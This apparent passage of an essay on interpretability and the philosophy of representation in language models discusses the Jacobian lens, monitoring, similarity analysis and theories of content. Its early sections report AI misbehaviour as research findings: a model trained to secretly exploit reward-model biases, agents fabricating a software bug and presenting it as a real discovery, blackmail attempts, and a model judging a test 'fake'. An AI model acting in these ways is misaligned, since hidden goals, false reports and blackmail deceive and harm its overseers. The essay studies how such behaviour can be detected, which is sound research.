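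A model from Marks and colleagues had a hidden objective. Its training taught it that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, have biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It also learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" ranked among the top 25 at the start of its replies, even to questions like "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens did not show them in the model that had it.

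This is an impressive result for a method that needs no examples of the hidden objective. But the model had both a belief that reward models are biased and a goal of exploiting those biases, and the words "reward" and "bias" fit either. A model that knew about the biases and wanted to report them might produce the same list. The researchers also knew which words to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have to pick out "reward" and "bias" from a list that also contained "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

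The team also tried to change which words were active. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on its principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then gave it 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and asked for a progress report, without interrupting to ask for reflections. On a scale from 0 for full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. After the training, words such as "honestly" and "ethical" were more active before the model wrote anything.

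Ablating the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22. The same ablation left the untrained model at 0.25, so the edit didn't simply make models less honest. On a second test, which used role-plays with secret instructions to mislead the user, ablation reversed only part of the improvement and made the untrained model somewhat more deceptive.

### What a disposition to produce words shows about content

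Chalmers distinguishes evidence about what causes a state from evidence about what the state does. The Jacobian lens selects patterns only by their effect on the words a model produces. A pattern's place in the list for "spider" therefore doesn't show that spiders, or even texts about spiders, normally activate it.

The swaps provide some of the missing evidence. Replacing the "spider" direction with "ant" changed the model's answer about the number of legs, which shouldn't have happened if the direction only made the model more likely to write "spider". In another experiment, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The lens also detected the English word "big" while the model was working out the opposite of "small" in Chinese, and replacing it with "long" changed the Chinese answer to match. These patterns seem to encode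 concepts that the model uses in several ways, not just spellings. Whether the concepts concern things in the world or only their role in language remains open, because the researchers measured only effects on the model's text.

The lists are weaker evidence of claims and attitudes. When the researchers told the model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied an unrelated sentence, a word for the bridge appeared anyway. Across 40 concepts, the forbidden one reached the top five in nearly every trial, as it did when the model was told to think about it. This is a harmless version of the problem with *kill* and *humans*. However, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of the trials with a prohibition and in none of the others. An interpreter can use such clues, but has to infer how "bridge" and "fail" are connected.

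The word "fake" is just as ambiguous. In the blackmail scenario it seems to reflect a judgement that the situation isn't real, and with the planted search results a judgement that someone else is lying. In a third case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. "Fake" appeared as the model wrote that it would add the bug, so here the word seems to describe the model's own plan. A monitor that counts the word would treat an alert model and a dishonest one alike. A reader can tell these cases apart from the transcript, but a lens is most useful when the transcript is unclear.

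Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say the list shows separate concepts but not how they combine. The lens works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. Some lists make no sense to people, and roughly the first third of the layers produces little but noise.

They also found that some information affects behaviour without entering the list. Claude tracks the length of a line to decide where to break it, but number words were essentially absent from the list until the researchers asked for the length. Changing the "forties" to the "sixties" then changed the model's answer from 46 to 65, but the same change had no effect on where it broke the line. The lens might likewise miss a harmful behaviour that a model has practised often enough, so the researchers don't claim that monitoring with it would be sufficient.

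Outside experts disagree about how much to infer from the lists. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe words such as "fraud" and "poison" as "covert thoughts" and think that decoding them is crucial for alignment. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long are more cautious in their response, which Anthropic published alongside Dehaene and Naccache's in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The study found that the patterns the lens selects have unusually wide influence inside the model, and presented this as a sign that they form a single shared system. Butlin and colleagues reply that because the lens selects patterns for their effects, we should expect it to find influential ones, even if each has its influence in a different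 way.

This objection doesn't invalidate the swap results, because a pattern can have a large effect on words in general without producing the right number of legs for an ant. Butlin and colleagues themselves call the central finding significant and not at all predictable. The objection matters more for monitoring. If the selected patterns don't belong to one system through which all deliberate reasoning passes, a list with nothing suspicious in it gives less assurance that planning isn't happening elsewhere in the model.

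### Does a monitor need to know what a pattern stands for?

An engineer might reply that none of this matters as long as the monitor works. Anyone with enough labelled examples can measure how often a monitor catches a lie, even though philosophers still disagree about what a frog's eye represents. If the monitor catches nearly all lies and rarely raises a false alarm, it seems unnecessary to ask whether the pattern it reads stands for deception, stress, or nothing.

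Chalmers considers a similar objection and concedes that an account of a system's calculations that doesn't mention beliefs or goals will often predict its behaviour better than one that does. But he replies that such an account may be too complex for people to understand, doesn't explain why the system acted, and can miss patterns that hold across many cases. The first two replies won't persuade an engineer who only wants an alarm. The third might, because an alarm has to work in cases its makers didn't collect.

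Suppose researchers train a monitor on 500 lies and 500 honest answers. The prompt told the model to lie for 95% of the lies and 5% of the honest answers, and the monitor learns to detect that instruction. It classifies 950 of the 1,000 examples correctly. Later, the model starts to lie without being told to, and the instruction is present for only 5% of the lies, the same rate as for honest answers. On another 500 lies and 500 honest answers, the monitor catches 25 lies and correctly passes 475 honest answers, so its accuracy falls to 50%. More examples of the original kind would not have revealed the problem.

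Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in much this way when tested on negated statements. The engineer can respond by training on negations too, and on every other variation someone can think of. That is good practice, but choosing the variations already involves a view about content. Negation is a fair test of a truth probe because a claim and its negation can't both be true, but it would be an odd test of a probe meant only to detect an unusual writing style.

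Knowing what a pattern represents doesn't guarantee reliable prediction either. A pattern could stand for deception and still be wrong in some cases, or be inactive during a lie that the model produces out of habit. For a narrow task whose conditions stay the same, a well-tested monitor may be enough. The grid system's conditions may change, because engineers may rewire the grid. A monitor that associates a pattern with turning off switch 4 would give them no reason to watch switch 7, whereas knowing that the system's goal is to cut the hospital's power would.

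The blackmail experiment shows how far a model's behaviour can depart from its test record when circumstances change. The model attempted no blackmail in 180 runs without the ablation, but its rate was 7% after the ablation. If the true rate had been 7% without the ablation too, and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no attempts would have been about two in a million. The record alone would therefore have given strong statistical grounds for ruling out a rate of 7%. The lists containing "fake" and "fictional" gave a reason to doubt that the record would carry over to situations the model took to be real. More runs of the same test could not have provided that reason, because the model would still have recognised it as a test.

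## Why the distinction matters for cognitive science

Cognitive scientists also have to explain behaviour that stays appropriate in circumstances nobody has tested. In an example Yetman takes from Nicholas Shea, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder by whatever route is open. We could explain each trip by the nerve signals and muscle movements involved, but each would need a different explanation. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is and has the goal of reaching it, one explanation covers all the trips, including routes it has never taken.

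A good explanation must do more than cover many cases, because a tautology like "what happens, happens" covers every case without explaining any of them. An explanation that refers to a representation also predicts particular mistakes. For example, if a squirrel represents a feeder's location and someone moves the feeder while the squirrel is away, the squirrel should go to the old place first.

In a 1982 book on vision, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system calculates and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps that transform them, and the implementation level covers its physical parts. Claims about what a system represents belong mainly to the algorithmic level. For example, GPT-J and a mechanical adding machine match at the computational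 level because both add numbers, but they differ at the algorithmic level because GPT-J combines numbers represented as points on a helix, while the machine turns wheels with ten positions.

Claims that a system works by representing things need the strict sense of "representation". In the loose sense, even a program that looks up every answer in a stored list works by representing, since it passes through intermediate states as it finds the right entry. Ramsey complained that the loose sense makes such claims vacuous.

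### Are language models look-up tables?

A look-up table pairs inputs with outputs. A multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 lists every product in that range but not 13 × 12. Any finite set of input-output pairs can be stored in such a table, so in principle a table could reproduce whatever a language model does.

Several critics have described language models in roughly these terms. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called them systems that haphazardly stitch together sequences from their training text. Yetman points out that this could describe the task, which is to continue text according to how words combine. Nobody disputes that description, and it leaves open how a model performs the task. It could also be a claim that the model's algorithm draws answers from a stored table of sequences. Only this second claim competes with the view that models use representations.

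No network could store a table of every possible prompt, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> prompts of just 20 tokens. But a table would only need to cover the prompts that people are likely to write, and large networks can memorise a great deal. A fair test therefore needs inputs that the training text can't have contained. The Othello-GPT study used withheld games for this, and an experiment on colour applied the same kind of test to a general language model.

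### Colours in a rotated world

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, gave GPT-3 a list of colour codes with their names. Each code has three numbers, for red, green and blue light, so (255, 0, 0) is red. The list had 63 examples: six basic colours and 57 others from one region of the colour space, such as shades of red. The model then got a code from elsewhere, such as navy blue, and had to supply the name. (Some later accounts, including *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), describe the task the other way round, from names to codes.)

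To rule out memorised codes, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the colour space, which gave each name a new code but kept the distances between colours. They compare this to being lost in the woods with someone who points east and calls it north. You would conclude from how the directions are related that west is south. As a further control, they assigned the names to codes at random, which destroyed those relations.

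They ran a similar test with compass directions, using small grids of zeros in which the position of a single 1 showed the direction. The examples might cover north, east and northeast, and the questions might cover south, west and southwest.

| | Colours, first answer right | Colours, right answer in top three | Directions, right answer in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 34% | 60% |
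| Rotated | 21% | 36% | 61% |
| Scrambled | 11% | 13% | 9% |

Yetman argues that a look-up table can't explain why GPT-3 did as well in the rotated world as in the original one. A table of real colour codes would have been useless in the rotated world. He concludes that the model had learned a representation of how colours are related and used it to work out where new colours belonged.

The colour scores support a weaker conclusion than that. Yetman thinks 34% may be too low, because "wine" counted as wrong for dark red. But any part of the right name counted as correct, so "blue" was a correct answer for navy blue, and blue was always among the examples. A model could therefore score points by copying the name of the nearest example. Copying would work equally well in the original and rotated worlds and fail in the scrambled one, which is the pattern in the table.

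Two other results suggest that copying probably doesn't explain everything. Patel and Pavlick found the same trend, with lower scores, when they accepted only the full name. And in the test with directions, the right answers weren't among the examples. GPT-3 evidently used relations between words that it had learned from text. The smaller models showed little sign of this, and the largest of them scored 19%, 18% and 16% on the three versions of the colour test.

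Yetman argues that look-up alone can't explain what models do, though he accepts that they sometimes use it. He cites evidence that they reproduce memorised text, and that this is more common in larger models and for passages that occur often in the training text.

### Approximate retrieval and compression

A defender of look-up tables can reply that a table needn't require exact matches. Yetman gives the example of a translation program that sorts English words by their pairs of letters. It has stored "kitten", with the pairs *ki*, *it*, *tt*, *te* and *en*, next to the French *chaton*. Three of the four pairs in "kitty" match, so the program can handle this new word by retrieving *chaton* again.

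Yetman replies that such a program still works by representing, since it compares the input with stored representations of letter pairs. That seems right, but the critic can accept it and still have a point. "Kitchen" contains *ki*, *it* and *en*, so if the program has no better match, it will translate "kitchen" as *chaton*, just as it does "kitten". This is because the program represents how words are spelled, not what they mean. Once both sides agree that there are representations, the dispute is about what they stand for.

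The writer Ted Chiang raised another objection in 2023, comparing a language model to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG saves space by discarding detail, then fills the gaps with plausible guesses. Chiang thought this could explain how a model produces text that looks new without being able to reason.

Yetman accepts Chiang's comparison, since the best predictor of some data is also the best compressor of it, but thinks a model might develop representations by compressing its data. For example, the shortest way to store a list of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 is to store a rule for adding. This answers Chiang only in part, because it shows that compression and representation are compatible, but a real JPEG compresses a picture of a cat without any state that stands for cats. Whether a given model has learned the rule or only stored a blurry copy of the list depends on its internal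 workings.

Success on a new task doesn't settle that either. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, whose partner phones to ask her to collect the children from school. She has never driven there from work, yet she arrives home with them. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road in turn, or turned right at each junction out of habit and reached the school because the streets happened to lead there.

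We have other reasons to trust such a test when it is given to a child or a crow. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, points out that their brains resemble those of adult humans and share an evolutionary history with them. When a child passes a test, it is therefore reasonable to suppose that what happens in the child's head is similar to what happens in an adult's. A language model lacks that background and was trained on much of the internet, so the same score is weaker evidence. Grzankowski concludes that we have to look at the processes inside the model.

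### Comparing networks with brains

A direct comparison of a network with a brain runs into the problem that no one knows which unit corresponds to which neuron. A language model has no obvious counterpart to the concept cell that responded to Halle Berry, and the two systems don't even have the same number of parts. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed a way round this in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Instead of matching the parts, researchers compare how each system arranges the same items:

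1. Show both systems the same items and record an activity pattern for each.
2. Within each system, calculate the distance between every pair of patterns.
3. Check whether the pairs that are far apart in one system are also far apart in the other, usually by calculating a correlation.

Suppose a network with two units gives the patterns (1, 1) for a cat, (1, 4) for a dog and (5, 4) for a car. Three recording sites in a brain give (1, 1, 1), (1, 7, 1) and (1, 7, 9). We can't subtract a list of three numbers from a list of two, but we can compare the distances:

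| Pair | Distance in the network | Distance in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 3 | 6 |
| dog and car | 4 | 8 |
| cat and car | 5 | 10 |

The distances rise together, so the correlation is 1. Real studies use more items. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, for example, used 96 pictures, which make 4,560 pairs. Half of the pictures showed animate things.

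The method can show how a brain reorganises its input. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes recordings from two areas of the monkey brain that respond to faces. In the middle area, different faces seen from the same angle produced similar patterns. In the area further forward, the same face produced similar patterns when seen from different angles. A probe might have found information about identity in both areas, but the distances between patterns show which differences each area emphasises.

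### Do models converge?

Huh and colleagues used related measurements when they proposed in 2024 that capable models are converging on a single representation of reality. Researchers publishing in 2026 disagree about how far this convergence goes, partly because they have measured different things.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found mainly local agreement between models. They also point out that similarity scores can mislead, because models with more units per layer can score higher by chance, and models with more layers give researchers more chances to pick a pair of layers that happen to match.

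*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the conclusion that only neighbourhoods converge. The earlier comparison used relations such as "is a neighbour of" for local structure but exact numbers for global structure. When the 2026 paper compared relations at both scales, agreement held at both and generally grew as models became more capable. Agreement weakened when the distances themselves had to match.

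Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured agreement between 16 language models' representations of web passages at different scales. Across all pairs of passages, the average correlation was about 0.53, but only about 0.10 when they restricted the comparison to each passage's closest neighbours. Agreement was also lower for sentences that shared a grammatical form (0.33) than for a varied set (0.48). Models seem to sort text into broad topics in similar ways and to differ over finer distinctions.

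*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people. The researchers had a text-only model and a model that also accepts images pick the odd one out from sets of three objects. From 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects, they calculated, for each model, the 66 dimensions that best accounted for its answers. Many of the dimensions made sense to people, and the objects formed groups much like those in human judgements. The arrangement of the objects along these dimensions also matched activity in several brain regions, including ones that respond strongly to faces, bodies and places.

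This is good evidence that the models' answers have a human-like structure. But Du and colleagues built the dimensions from choices, not the models' internal activity, so in Chalmers's terms the method is behavioural. The match with people also has limits. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations derived from the text-only model LLaMA3-70B to predict which object people would pick. The predictions' accuracy stayed below about 68%, the ceiling the study estimated from how far people agree with one another.

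The choice of task can also matter. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) measured similarity between concepts using three tasks: listing an object's features, picking the odd one out, and rating pairs. People's answers gave much the same structure on each task, but the models' answers did not. The structure from the models' feature lists explained 78% of the variation in people's odd-one-out structure, while the structure from the models' pair ratings explained 14%. Newer models may be more consistent, but a single-task study can't show this.

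### The same geometry with different content

Even a perfect match between two systems' distances wouldn't show that their patterns stand for the same things. Suppose each of two networks has a unit whose activity stands for how probable the network takes a claim to be:

| Claim | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| It will rain tomorrow | 0.6 | 0.4 |
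| Cats lay eggs | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The distances between the claims are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 in both networks, so representational similarity analysis shows perfect agreement between them. But the second network represents cats as laying eggs and Paris as probably not being in France.

Matching distances can also come from different properties of the same items. A network that responds only to fur will put a cat near a dog and far from a car, and so will a network that represents kinds of animal. More items help distinguish the two, particularly items like a hairless cat that separate the properties, but researchers have to think of those items first.

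Models may also converge because they learn from similar data. The months already form a circle in the word counts of Wikipedia, so two networks could both learn the circle by compressing similar text. Huh and colleagues' single reality might then be reality as people describe it in writing. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* treats this as an open problem for any theory of what AI systems represent.

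Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give much more weight to relations between internal states. They argue that meaning comes from conceptual role, which depends on these relations, and that language models probably capture important parts of meaning. If they are right, two systems whose states stand in all the same relations would share these meanings. But distance is only one of those relations, and the two networks in the table would draw opposite conclusions from the same distances, so they also differ in conceptual role.

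### Explaining without representations

Some philosophers think that cognitive science needs representations less than many researchers suppose. In 1995 Tim van Gelder argued that much of cognition may be less like a computer than like James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turned a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine sped up, the arms swung outwards and a linkage narrowed the steam valve, which slowed the engine down. An engineer could get the same result with a device that uses representations to measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate how far to move the valve. Van Gelder argued that Watt's governor works without representations, because the arms and the engine continuously influence each other, and equations for how they change together explain everything the governor does.

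The governor is an awkward example for Yetman because it seems to meet his own four conditions for representation, yet he mentions van Gelder's kind of feedback loop as an alternative to representation. The angle of the arms carries information about the engine's speed, the linkage can use that information, and this keeps the speed steady under many loads. Chalmers, who allows that a thermostat represents the temperature, could accept that the governor represents the engine's speed. Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs a stricter condition.

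In 1994, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio suggested a better way to decide which systems need representations. They accepted that feedback may be enough when the relevant object is present and acting on the system, but argued that some problems are "representation-hungry", such as reasoning about things that are absent or don't exist. A squirrel that sets off for a feeder it can't see faces such a problem, and so does a language model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing the "spider" direction with "ant" changed Claude's answer, although there was no spider present and the word wasn't in the prompt. It is hard to describe this result without saying that something in the model stood in for spiders.

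Frances Egan keeps representations but gives their content a smaller role in explanation. On her deflationary view, a computational theory explains an ability by specifying the mathematical function that a mechanism calculates. The account of what the mechanism's states stand for in the world is a gloss that theorists add to show how the calculation helps the organism in its environment. For example, a unit that subtracts one pixel's brightness from its neighbour's is an edge detector in a camera, but nobody would call it that if it did the same subtraction on readings from two thermometers. On this view, "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing" could both be acceptable glosses on the frog's signal, depending on what a biologist wants to explain.

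Treating content as a gloss on the mathematics fits much interpretability research, in which the mathematics is often clearer than the content. But it makes errors depend on the gloss too. When a shadow activates an edge detector, the detector subtracts correctly, and only the description "edge" makes the result a mistake. That may be acceptable for a unit near the input, but it is harder to accept for a system that runs a hospital's power supply. We want to be able to say that such a system was wrong about which switch does what, regardless of what anyone hoped to explain.

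A more radical sceptic would drop even the gloss, arguing that if we know every step of a system's algorithm, we can predict everything it does. This sceptic uses "algorithm" more narrowly than Marr, to mean the steps without any account of what the states stand for. Kriegeskorte and Kievit similarly concede that researchers might not need the concept of representation if they could predict the activity of all the brain's neurons and the resulting behaviour.

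Artificial networks let researchers test whether representations are still useful once a system's activity can be fully predicted. Anyone with a network's weights can already predict all its activity by running it, yet researchers still look for representations. For example, running GPT-J on 6 + 9 doesn't reveal why its wrong answers to addition problems are so often off by exactly 10. The idea that the model tracks the units digit separately at least suggests a reason.

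Chalmers calls himself an explanatory pluralist, someone who thinks most things that need explaining have several good explanations. He can therefore accept that a list of a system's steps often predicts better and still keep explanations that mention goals, since both can be true. This seems the right response to the sceptic, but it doesn't make every representational explanation a good one. Chalmers also expects some of the vocabulary to change, since "belief" and "desire" are rough human categories and an AI system's psychology may be quite unlike ours.

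### Testing theories of content

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines whether language models satisfy the main philosophical theories of representation. Researchers can also use networks to test the theories themselves. They can record every unit in a network, copy the network, edit it, and retrain it from the same starting point with one thing changed, which they can't do with an animal such as a frog.

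One such experiment could separate theories based on information from theories based on structure. An experimenter could start with a language model whose patterns for the weekdays form a circle, swap the patterns for Tuesday and Friday, and adjust the weights that read them so that the model gives the same answers as before. The patterns would carry the same information, but some neighbouring days would no longer have neighbouring patterns. The experimenter would then teach both versions of the model something new that depends on which days are adjacent. If the altered model learned more slowly, the match between the circle and the order of the week would be helping the original model learn. If both learned equally fast, the circle would no longer be a good example for a structural theory.

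Another experiment could bear on whether a network state that responds to fur stands for fur, as on Neander's theory, or for cats, as on Millikan's. The experimenter could train the network further on hairless cats and see which parts change. The state itself might start to respond to hairless cats, as we would expect if its function were to track cats. Or it might keep responding only to fur while later layers learned to rely on other cues.

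Neither result would refute a theory outright, because its defenders could say that the further training changed what the state represents. But repeating such experiments on many networks would show whether the description "fur" or "cat" better predicts how a system will learn.
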